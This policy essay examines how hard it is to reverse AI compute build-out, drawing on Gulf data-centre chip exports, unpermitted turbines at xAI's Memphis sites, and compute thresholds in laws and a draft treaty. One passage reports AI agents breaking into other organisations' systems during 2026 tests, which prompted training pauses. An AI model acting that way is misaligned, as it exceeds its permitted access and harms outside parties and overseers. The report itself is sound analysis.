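In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma that regulators face with any new technology. Early on, they can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the 1900s. It considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem and could not have foreseen how cars would affect cities.

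Collingridge mainly advised people deciding under ignorance to prefer options they can correct later, rather than to forecast better. Mistakes in such options show up quickly and cost little to fix. By that standard, building a campus in small phases is good because it gives objectors more chances to stop the project, although it may also help the owner avoid objections.

The American historian Thomas Hughes traced the difficulty to people and organisations. In a 1969 article, *Technological Momentum in History*, he followed engineers at the German chemical company BASF who had learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. After the First World War they needed a new use for their skills and plant, so they turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. Cheap oil and the Depression made the petrol unprofitable. In December 1933 IG Farben, which by then included BASF, signed a contract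 with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it. In a later essay Hughes argued that society shapes young systems more than old ones, but that pressure on many parts at once can still redirect an old one, as fuel prices and emissions laws did with American carmakers in the 1970s.

The two theories suggest different remedies. If Collingridge is right, earlier information would help a great deal, because a government that learned of a danger while a campus was still being planned could act on it. If Hughes is right, a well-informed government might still fail, because engineers, lenders and ministries would look for new reasons to keep the system going. If a campus lost its main tenant, for example, its owners would look for another tenant rather than close it.

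### The Gulf campuses, phase by phase

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres with American chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42, which the country's national security adviser controls, would build it. The computing would go to large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Lennart Heim, a researcher quoted in ChinaTalk, estimated that the full campus could support 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

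At this stage the United States could have withdrawn everything, but doing so would have offended an ally and given up what the United States was getting in return. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. ChinaTalk puts the promised Emirati investment at about $200 billion, but questions how much of it was new.

In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first chip approvals. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged the department to publish those requirements. In a later Humain order, 6,000 similar chips accounted for 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, which is less than half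 of the campus's first 200 megawatts and under 2 per cent of its planned 5 gigawatts. Withholding the chips before they shipped would have cost Nvidia very little if, as ChinaTalk argues, other buyers would have taken every chip it could make.

The first batch of advanced American AI chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the country's ambassador in Washington (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*). The United States could still refuse further shipments, and its export rules still covered any transfer of the chips within the UAE, but it couldn't retrieve the delivered chips by refusing a licence. The Emirati authorities could also cut the site's power at any time, while Washington would have to work through the companies that ran the site.

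The largest change came on 10 July, when the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to the UAE government and to approved companies. Those companies include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and five other American firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Officials could previously stop a shipment to these buyers by doing nothing, but now anyone in Washington who wants to slow the project has to start a dispute.

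Washington could legally restore the licence requirement quickly. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the department issued the rule without advance notice or public comment because the law exempts export controls from both. The same exemption would presumably cover a rule restoring the licences. If G42 and Core42 don't become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list, so inaction would again stop exports to them. The American firms have no such deadline.

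A reversal would be more painful politically. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* links the rule to the UAE's part in that war, which included dozens of airstrikes. Withdrawing access would therefore mean taking back a reward for military help. G42 reportedly plans to move under majority American ownership, which would bring it more firmly under American law but also give American investors a reason to defend its chip supply. In a private deal in January 2025, the Emirati national security adviser and others also agreed to buy 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company for $500 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

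Despite this activity, little of the campus has been built. In *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an executive at Khazna, the company building the campus, said that crews had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and stored hundreds of pieces of equipment on site. In late October The National still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, but called progress on the first phase unclear and said that everything beyond it was still only planned. Even if both buildings open on time, the United States could still withhold the chips for the other 96 per cent of the planned capacity.

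The war also showed how much of the plan could still change. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the remaining capacity across the country, with air defences and some underground sites. Planners could redraw most of the campus because so little of it had been built. The first phase will stay where it is, near an air base that Iran has targeted, with added protection. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale, because the danger became obvious only after crews had started the first buildings.

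Hughes's theory has less support. American controls did loosen as construction advanced, as momentum would predict, but the war is a simpler explanation. Saudi Arabia has chip plans of its own, yet Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that it did not receive the same status as the UAE. Humain's next project with Nvidia would use about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. As long as Saudi buyers need licences, Washington can slow that expansion by leaving applications unanswered, though this would now disappoint an American company too.

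### Chips that need replacing

The best reason to doubt that AI capacity is irreversible is that most of its value is in equipment that wears out much faster than a railway or a dam. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that owners replace chips and servers every three to six years. They cite an estimate from New Street Research, an investment firm, that a year's depreciation on this equipment costs about seven times as much as a year's electricity. If the equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's figure, an owner would have to spend $4.3 billion to $8.7 billion a year per gigawatt to keep it up to date.

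Each replacement gives the supplier another chance to refuse to sell. If a campus with chips of evenly spread ages were cut off and kept retiring them on the usual schedule, it would lose half its capacity within 18 months to three years. It would fall behind its competitors sooner. The capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, a campus that matched the largest site today and then stopped growing would have about an eleventh of the largest site's capacity in two years.

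These calculations slightly overstate the supplier's leverage, because owners replace most chips when newer ones become more profitable, which can be well before the old ones fail. A government under embargo could keep the old ones running. If it had installed all its chips at once, as the UAE may nearly do in its first buildings, it might not retire any for several years. A relative decline in capacity would also reassure only a rival. A regulator who fears what can be done with 100,000 chips would still face the same 100,000, and better training methods may let them do more.

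The threat to stop supplies also weakens if the buyer can go elsewhere. In 2025, SemiAnalysis analysts discussed by ChinaTalk thought China lacked the capacity to export its own AI chips. The UAE's ambassador has since said that his country does not intend to switch to other systems. China's capacity or the UAE's intentions could change before the Gulf's first chips need replacing, which on the usual schedule would be between 2029 and 2032.

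Reversal is easier in one respect, because an owner can ship the chips abroad and leave the building empty. But the Brookings researchers warn that someone could smuggle Nvidia's standalone H100 and H200 chips, so an empty building doesn't prove that the capacity is gone.

Modest financial penalties may achieve less than a supply cut-off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a prolonged war in which Emirati projects took a year longer, construction costs excluding computing equipment rose by 20 per cent, and owners paid 1 per cent of their capital spending each year for war insurance. Returns in the UAE fell to 7.8 per cent below those in the United States. If a war would lower returns no further than that, a modest tariff or fine is unlikely to drive builders away.

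### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, rather than on a set date.

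The companies paused voluntarily, despite strong commercial reasons to continue. This is good evidence that an owner can stop using capacity in a particular way, even in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence that anyone will leave a data centre idle, because chips taken off a training run can serve customers or do other research.

Leaving chips completely idle would cost much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, idling a gigawatt for two weeks would forgo about $900 million. A company might accept that loss after a frightening incident, but a government that wanted a year-long pause would be asking companies to give up more than $20 billion per gigawatt. A pause is also easy to end because the buildings, chips and staff stay in place, so whoever imposed it has to keep renewing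 the decision.

### How much depends on political will

Only the informational obstacle can stop a government that is willing to accept any loss. If unknown people hold copies of a model, no law or payment will recover them all. The chance of reversal (v in the earlier game) is close to zero for a released model and close to one for chips that a supplier has not yet shipped, provided the buyer has no other source. A single campus can involve both values, so calling the whole site reversible or irreversible is misleading.

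Physical plant falls somewhere between the two. Substations and buildings can last for decades, but they can't compute anything without chips. A government that has removed the chips would still need to watch the site, because with the buildings and power supply already in place, the owner could install new chips in months rather than years.

The financial obstacle depends mostly on who pays. At Epoch AI's average costs, buying out the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would take about $7.6 billion, minus the chips' resale value. That is a large sum for a regulator but about 1 per cent of what America's largest technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026. When a government says it can't afford to reverse a project of this size, the reason is often that it doesn't want to.

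Political dependence is almost by definition a matter of will, but it can still be a strong obstacle to reversal. The officials who would have to act may need the tax revenue, the ally or the service, and they tend to have more reasons not to act as the site grows. Waiting for the chips to age avoids most of that conflict. This is reasonable for a government that mainly wants to keep a rival's capacity from growing, since it can refuse the replacements, but it doesn't stop a training run that finishes in the first few months.

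## Data centres built ahead of their permits

A training run can finish soon after a site opens, so it matters whether the site is approved before it opens. In several recent American cases, builders started work or ran generators before they had the relevant permit, or before the neighbours knew about the project. The best documented dispute concerns Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which has powered two data centres near Memphis with gas turbines that had no air permits.

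These disputes are about air pollution, stormwater and planning. None of the authorities was trying to limit AI, so the cases are relevant to AI limits only by analogy. But they show in detail how a very large computing site can be running long before anyone has settled whether its power plant is legal.

### What a permit would have involved

The rules come from the federal Clean Air Act, although states usually issue the permits. In most places that meet federal air standards, a builder needs a permit before construction if the new plant could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. According to the *Complaint* (2026) of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI, the applicant must model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls, and the public can see the application and comment on it. Raychaudhuri and Volcovici, who investigated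 xAI's turbines for Reuters in July 2026, note that this process can take years.

Separate rules cover vehicles and other "mobile sources", so a builder who can get a turbine classed as mobile avoids the permit, the hearing and the delay. By the Carnegie paper's estimate, each day of delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $1.5 million.

### Thirty-five turbines at the first site

xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave the company permission to operate up to 15. xAI removed the other 20.

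Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025) reports that the county classed the turbines as "nonroad engines", a category with lighter oversight. This classification better explains how turbines could run without a permit than why the county then issued one. The NAACP and another group appealed. xAI said it was following all local and federal rules and called the appeal "politically driven".

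An anonymous online compilation, *Wiki/Primary documents*, says that the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one in December 2025 because it considered the appeal moot. If that account is right, the board never decided whether the county had classified the turbines correctly.

### Southaven, from three turbines to 69

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but most of its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator oversees them. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven site in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI vice-president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that the company planned to start with temporary gas turbines.

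MDEQ answered four days later in two paragraphs, which the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes. The agency wrote that the turbines needed no permit because each was "mobile", since it would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", since it would be there for less than twelve months.

The first three turbines were on site by 1 August. Emails attached to the complaint show how the plan then grew. On 18 August the company's consultants told MDEQ they expected to have 16 turbines. The plan grew to 17 by 6 September and to 18 four days later. On 11 December the consultants announced nine more.

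Although this looks like slicing, a simpler explanation is that xAI added turbines as it obtained them and as its chips needed power. The company had little reason to keep the steps small, because MDEQ had already exempted the turbines and its letter, as the NAACP quotes it, set no maximum number.

| Date | Turbines | Where the dispute stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | MDEQ had exempted them three days earlier |
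| 31 October 2025 | 18 | MZX Tech had applied to install a separate, permanent set |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | The state had not yet decided on that application |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sued on the same day |
| July 2026 | 59 | The NAACP had asked for an injunction |
| 30 July 2026 | 69 | xAI announced an agreement to remove them all |

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed the thresholds. MDEQ did not change its position. On 11 March, Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines, three weeks after the state's only public hearing on the project. At the time of the hearing, 27 turbines already stood at the site.

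Raychaudhuri and Volcovici found the count of 59 turbines, which had not been made public, in correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives. At least 57 of the turbines were in Mississippi. The company had publicly acknowledged only 27, but that figure was for January, so at least part of the gap reflects six months of growth rather than concealment.

On 30 July xAI announced an order agreed with MDEQ that set a fixed timetable for removing all 69 temporary turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The first turbines had arrived almost exactly twelve months earlier, and twelve months was MDEQ's limit for treating them as temporary. Campbell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* that removing them all would take another year. By October MDEQ had let some run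 for five more months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The permit made a real difference to the planned plant's emissions. The NAACP's engineer estimated that the 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,730 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. That is roughly seven times the threshold for a major source. The company's modelling put the permanent plant's emissions at almost 425 tons a year. But the company didn't wait for the cleaner plant before expanding the data centre, whose computing capacity roughly quadrupled between October 2025 and November 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures.

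### The case for calling a parked turbine mobile

The NAACP has asked a federal court in Mississippi to stop the turbines until they have permits, to require better pollution controls and to impose penalties. xAI said in a statement quoted in Power 107's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center* that the units comply with "all applicable laws".

In June 2026 the US Department of Justice sided with xAI by filing *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked the court to let the federal government join the case and then to dismiss it. The department said that restricting the turbines could threaten national security because xAI's systems support military operations, including operations involving Iran. It also argued that permitting was Mississippi's job and that the state had decided no permit was necessary. In July the head of the EPA backed the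 motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Six months earlier, his agency had said that such turbines could need permits. The EPA told Reuters that it was considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units.

The national security argument shows how quickly political dependence can develop. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the Pentagon relies on versions of xAI's Grok model for targeting and intelligence, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The government was making this argument less than a year after the first turbines reached Southaven. The argument supports keeping Grok available more than it supports keeping these turbines, since the model could presumably run on chips elsewhere.

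On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join a citizens' lawsuit but could not end it on its own authority, and she did not consider its security concerns relevant. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports.

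The company's reading looks weak. A federal standard cited in the complaint treats a turbine as stationary if it is not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is mounted on a vehicle for portability. A turbine that stays parked while it runs fits that description almost exactly. As for whether the turbines are exempt because they are "temporary", the complaint says that Mississippi's rules list fifteen kinds of exempt equipment and that none of them depends on how long the equipment stays.

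MDEQ said that it took the opinion seriously but was not a party to the case, and that the order did not bind it. It promised to bring its policies into line with the law, but only once the litigation ends, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The litigation could continue for some time. At the end of October the court had not ruled on the injunction, and on 30 November the government was seeking permission to appeal, as Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. Meanwhile, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

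If the removal timetable holds, the last temporary turbines will leave in mid-2027. A final judgment after that could still impose penalties, but it would come too late to shut the turbines down. The ruling would matter more to companies planning similar projects. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a win for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits. A letter like the one MDEQ sent in July 2025 would then offer much less reassurance.

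### Fines of thousands against delays of millions

The maximum Clean Air Act penalty is $124,426 per day of violation, according to the complaint. For one continuing violation from 1 August 2025 to the end of November 2026, the total would be about $60 million, and perhaps several times as much if the court counted the NAACP's claims separately. At $1.5 million a day, a 100-megawatt data centre, less than one-ninth the size of Colossus 2, would lose $60 million from a delay of about 40 days.

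A fine on this scale is unlikely to deter a builder who expects a permit to take a year or more. Builders have much more reason to worry about the chance of an injunction, because a court order to stop could leave chips without power.

xAI's second permit dispute in Southaven makes the same point with smaller numbers. At a meeting in July 2026, MDEQ learned that the company had begun construction on about 30 acres without the permits that protect nearby water from building-site runoff. Inspectors thought that work at one property had started around the beginning of the year. The agency issued two violation notices and said that it would seek the maximum of $25,000 a day. xAI told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, and said that it was cooperating. The data centre planned there is a $20 billion project, so the penalty would add about 0.03 per cent to the price.

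MDEQ was much tougher about the stormwater permit than it had been about the turbines. One likely reason is that it had never told the company it could build without that permit, whereas enforcing the air rules would have meant admitting its own letter was wrong.

### Four other sites

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has a 360-megawatt gas plant, large enough that it would normally need a major air permit, with environmental reviews and public involvement. Texas regulators instead let the developer, Crusoe, start with minor permits more often issued to dry cleaners and car repair shops, according to Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. The project therefore had regulatory approval, but through a lighter process than usual. A neighbour who lives about 500 yards from the plant said she learned of the project only after construction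 began in 2024. Crusoe replied that the site has contributed to Abilene's economy and helped to pay for fire trucks, schools and roads.

Meta's data centre near Bowling Green, Ohio, will get its power from a gas plant that a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams is building. The state's siting board approved the plant on 3 February 2026, less than three months after receiving the plans. Reuters reported in June that the draft air permit became public only in March, after construction had started. Residents would have had trouble finding out who the plant was for, since the paperwork named a Meta subsidiary called Liames LLC and the data centre had been called "Project Accordion" for nearly two years. Williams said its plants comply with state rules and pointed out that Ohio held a public hearing on the air permit in April. Meta said its partners must follow air-quality rules and that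 confidentiality agreements are standard when companies choose sites.

In August 2026, reporters flew a thermal drone over DataOne's partly finished campus in Vineland, New Jersey, and found at least 45 of its 62 gas generators running. The state said it had issued no permits for them and had no applications under review, according to Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* (2026). The state had not yet fully decided whether the site was breaking the rules. The city had already issued several stop-work orders. DataOne said it "remains committed" to meeting permitting requirements but did not answer specific questions about the generators.

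The fourth site is in Newton County, near Atlanta. The companies VoltaGrid and Serverfarm applied in 2025 to build a power plant there with 33 gas engines and 37 emergency diesel generators, then apparently began construction while the state was still reviewing the application. After a tip, Georgia's Environmental Protection Division ordered them to stop in early July 2026, before the plant could run, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn't have permits to start construction* (2026).

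### Four recurring steps

The cases suggest a common sequence, though few of them include every step. The builder gets the equipment classed as temporary or minor, the public hears little about it, the plant starts running, and an authority then approves what is already there.

| Site | Temporary or minor class | Limited public notice | Running | Approval of what exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Yes, "nonroad engines" | Yes, no permit process before the turbines ran | Yes | Yes, for 15 of up to 35 turbines |
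| Colossus 2 | Yes, "mobile" and "temporary" | Yes, one hearing after 27 turbines had arrived | Yes | Partly, for 41 different turbines |
| Stargate Abilene | Yes, minor permits | Yes | Yes | No, the minor permits came first |
| Bowling Green | None reported | Yes, until after construction began | Not by June 2026 | Partly, a draft air permit during construction |
| DataOne | None reported | Yes, no application to comment on | Yes | None by August 2026 |
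| Newton County | None reported | No, a review was under way | No | No, the state stopped the work |

Only Colossus 1 clearly shows all four steps. Colossus 2 comes close, but Mississippi's permit does not cover the temporary turbines, and under the state's rules a later permit does not excuse earlier unpermitted construction. The state approved a permanent gas plant on a site where the company had already built one.

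The temporary class also has an ordinary commercial use. Waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA, and a company with chips ready to install will look for anything that can supply power in the meantime. xAI applied for its permanent turbines within a month of getting the exemption. It may have wanted a stopgap, or it may have expected the state to find it harder to refuse a plant once the data centre depended on the site, and the records don't show which. The six turbines that appeared after the NAACP's formal warning in February are better evidence that the company was prepared to build despite a clear objection.

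### States that chose speed

Not all of this is evasion, because elected governments have invited builders to use faster or less regulated routes. Ohio passed a law in 2025 that lets certain power plants win approval in as little as 45 days without a public hearing. West Virginia exempted some data centres' private power networks from local zoning. The Trump administration wants faster permits for AI infrastructure, citing competition with China. The Data Center Coalition, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, says that developers are "committed to being responsible neighbors".

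In terms of the earlier game, Mississippi looks like a defender that gains from the building and so has little wish to resist. MDEQ agreed to the turbines before the first one arrived, so the fait accompli fell on the residents, who had no say in the exemption and whose main remedy is a slow lawsuit. Secrecy can widen that gap between officials and residents. Ohio has shielded large projects such as data centres from public records laws, and officials who release the information could face criminal charges. Supporters say the measure protects sensitive business information. After criticism in Wisconsin, Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements.

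These cases can't show how common the pattern is. They became known because neighbours complained, reporters flew drones or lawyers asked for records, and a plant that got its permit on time would rarely make the news. Cleanview, cited by Reuters, counts at least 57 off-grid power plants that companies have proposed or begun building for individual American data centres, with a combined capacity of 73,000 megawatts. Reuters found over a dozen that authorities had approved in less than a year with hardly any warning to people living nearby. This suggests limited notice is fairly common. Running without any permit may be much rarer, since only two of the 57 plants were operating when Reuters reported.

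### Sites that authorities held up

As of the latest reports, no official order had shut down a running power plant at any of the six sites. When turbines were removed from the two Colossus sites, permits allowed other turbines to stay or replace them. At Vineland, generators were running despite several stop-work orders from the city. The Georgia order is more encouraging for regulators because it stopped work on a plant, but the plant's application was still under review and the state could still approve it.

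Local governments have had some success at an earlier stage. Springfield, Missouri, adopted a moratorium on data centres that held up a planned project, and the developer's company sued. On 9 November 2026 a judge refused to suspend the moratorium while the case continues, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). The result isn't a reliable precedent even within the region, because in October plaintiffs linked to the same developer won an injunction against a similar moratorium in Benton County.

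The Springfield judge reasoned that the company had failed to show irreparable harm. A company with a finished building, installed chips and waiting customers would probably have found that easier.

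## How fixed limits miss gradual growth

None of the permits in those disputes covered computing. The European Union, California and New York have laws that mention it, but these set thresholds for the computing used to train a model and impose duties on whoever exceeds them. A company can install as many chips as it likes without reaching a threshold, as long as it doesn't use them to train a large enough model.

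A numerical limit lets developers work out in advance whether a training run will exceed it, and it leaves treaty partners less room to argue about its meaning than a vaguer standard would. But an AI programme can keep growing in ways the limit doesn't measure, by adding sites, training the same model repeatedly, finding better methods, or handing more of its research to AI systems.

### What the laws count

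The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", mainly those with unusually high capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online edition of the text as of July 2026. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds an equivalent capability or impact.

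California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general models trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, even though the total is still below it.

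Every such developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same count and revenue test. The bill text from the New York State Senate also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a prohibition, but a developer can comply by filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

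California's legislators knew that their fixed limit would not cover every risk. They wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

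Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the job. Sixteen H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for a year, would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a fiftieth of the EU's number and a five-hundredth of California's. (The speed of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers. For the 8-bit numbers behind Epoch AI's figures, an H100 is about twice as fast.)

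The largest sites, by contrast, could reach the legal thresholds within days. Colossus 2, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three hours and 10²⁶ in 32 hours, assuming 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation. Even the 120,000 H100-equivalents that Stargate Abilene added in the last three months of 2025 could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ in 12 days. Real runs take longer because developers rarely give a whole site to one job. But a site of this size usually spends a year or more under construction before anyone can start a run on it, and none of the three laws requires its owner to report anything about computing capacity during that time.

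### A draft treaty with caps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed something much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to stop anyone from building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until researchers know how to make it safe, because they think it could otherwise cause human extinction.

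| What the draft limits | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model ("post-training") | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any other training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance |
| A group of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The cap on training was already below the frontier when MIRI published it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so the researchers chose to err on the low side and allow for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels and obliged its parties to scrap dozens of large warships. The cap on post-training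 would prohibit anyone from heavily modifying existing models, many of which are already public.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

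Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip threshold and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but some smaller groups might have to move. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

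The researchers chose 16 because very few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because training on so few is slow. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. With the more cautious assumptions of the example above, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years.

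The limit would be hard to enforce because smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They suggest that countries could declare their largest sites within ten days and then move on to smaller ones, although this would give a dishonest government more opportunities to hide the smaller sites.

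Scher and colleagues also admit that the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, that a government might run a secret project, and that the scheme assumes AI will keep needing large numbers of chips. The political will to adopt the scheme doesn't exist. They nevertheless kept the same thresholds in a shorter version they presented at a conference in 2026.

The treaty's most relevant weakness for gradual growth is that it would leave the chips in existence. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a government that later left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips in place, breakout time could be very short. A site as large as Colossus 2, at 40 per cent utilisation, would pass the 10²⁴ cap in about 19 minutes. Doubling the lawful, declared capacity would halve that time without breaking any rule. To address this, the draft would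 let the United States and China jointly limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, but it wouldn't require them to.

### Adding sites together

A per-site limit can fail even if every site stays within it. The next table extends the 16-chip example, assuming every cluster runs at the same rate for a year.

| Clusters of 16 H100s | Total chips | Combined FLOP in a year | Comparable limit |
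|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 × 10²³ | None |
| 5 | 80 | 10²⁴ | MIRI's training cap |
| 50 | 800 | 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Twice California's number |

The thousand clusters would have cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, too much for hobbyists but affordable for a large company or a state. They would contain only about a sixth of the computing power that Meta's Prometheus campus had in October 2025.

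The sum overstates the danger if the clusters work separately, since a thousand separate jobs would produce a thousand small models. To train one large model, the clusters would have to exchange results constantly, which with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. A rule for adding sites together therefore has to define when separate machines count as one cluster. MIRI's draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. It also forbids owners from splitting up a cluster or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

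The test of whether clusters are working on the same job is the most important one, because it would still apply if better methods let clusters work together over slow connections. It is also the hardest to check. An inspector needs to know what small clusters are doing, but the draft exempts them from monitoring because watching them all would be impractical. The draft relies instead on whistleblowers and on "reasonable efforts" to follow chip sales.

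If a law capped capacity per site and used Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb to define a site, builders could avoid the cap by putting the next building 11 km away. Builders can also have innocent reasons for spreading out, such as the threat of Iranian attacks on the UAE's campus. Dispersing that campus would make the country's capacity look smaller under a per-site limit, even though the total would be the same.

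### Runs that build on earlier runs

Developers usually train a model on a large body of data, then teach it particular skills in smaller rounds of training, and may run several of these rounds before replacing the model. Suppose a law covered only single runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could use 4 × 10²⁵ for the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ for each of three later rounds, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the law would never apply.

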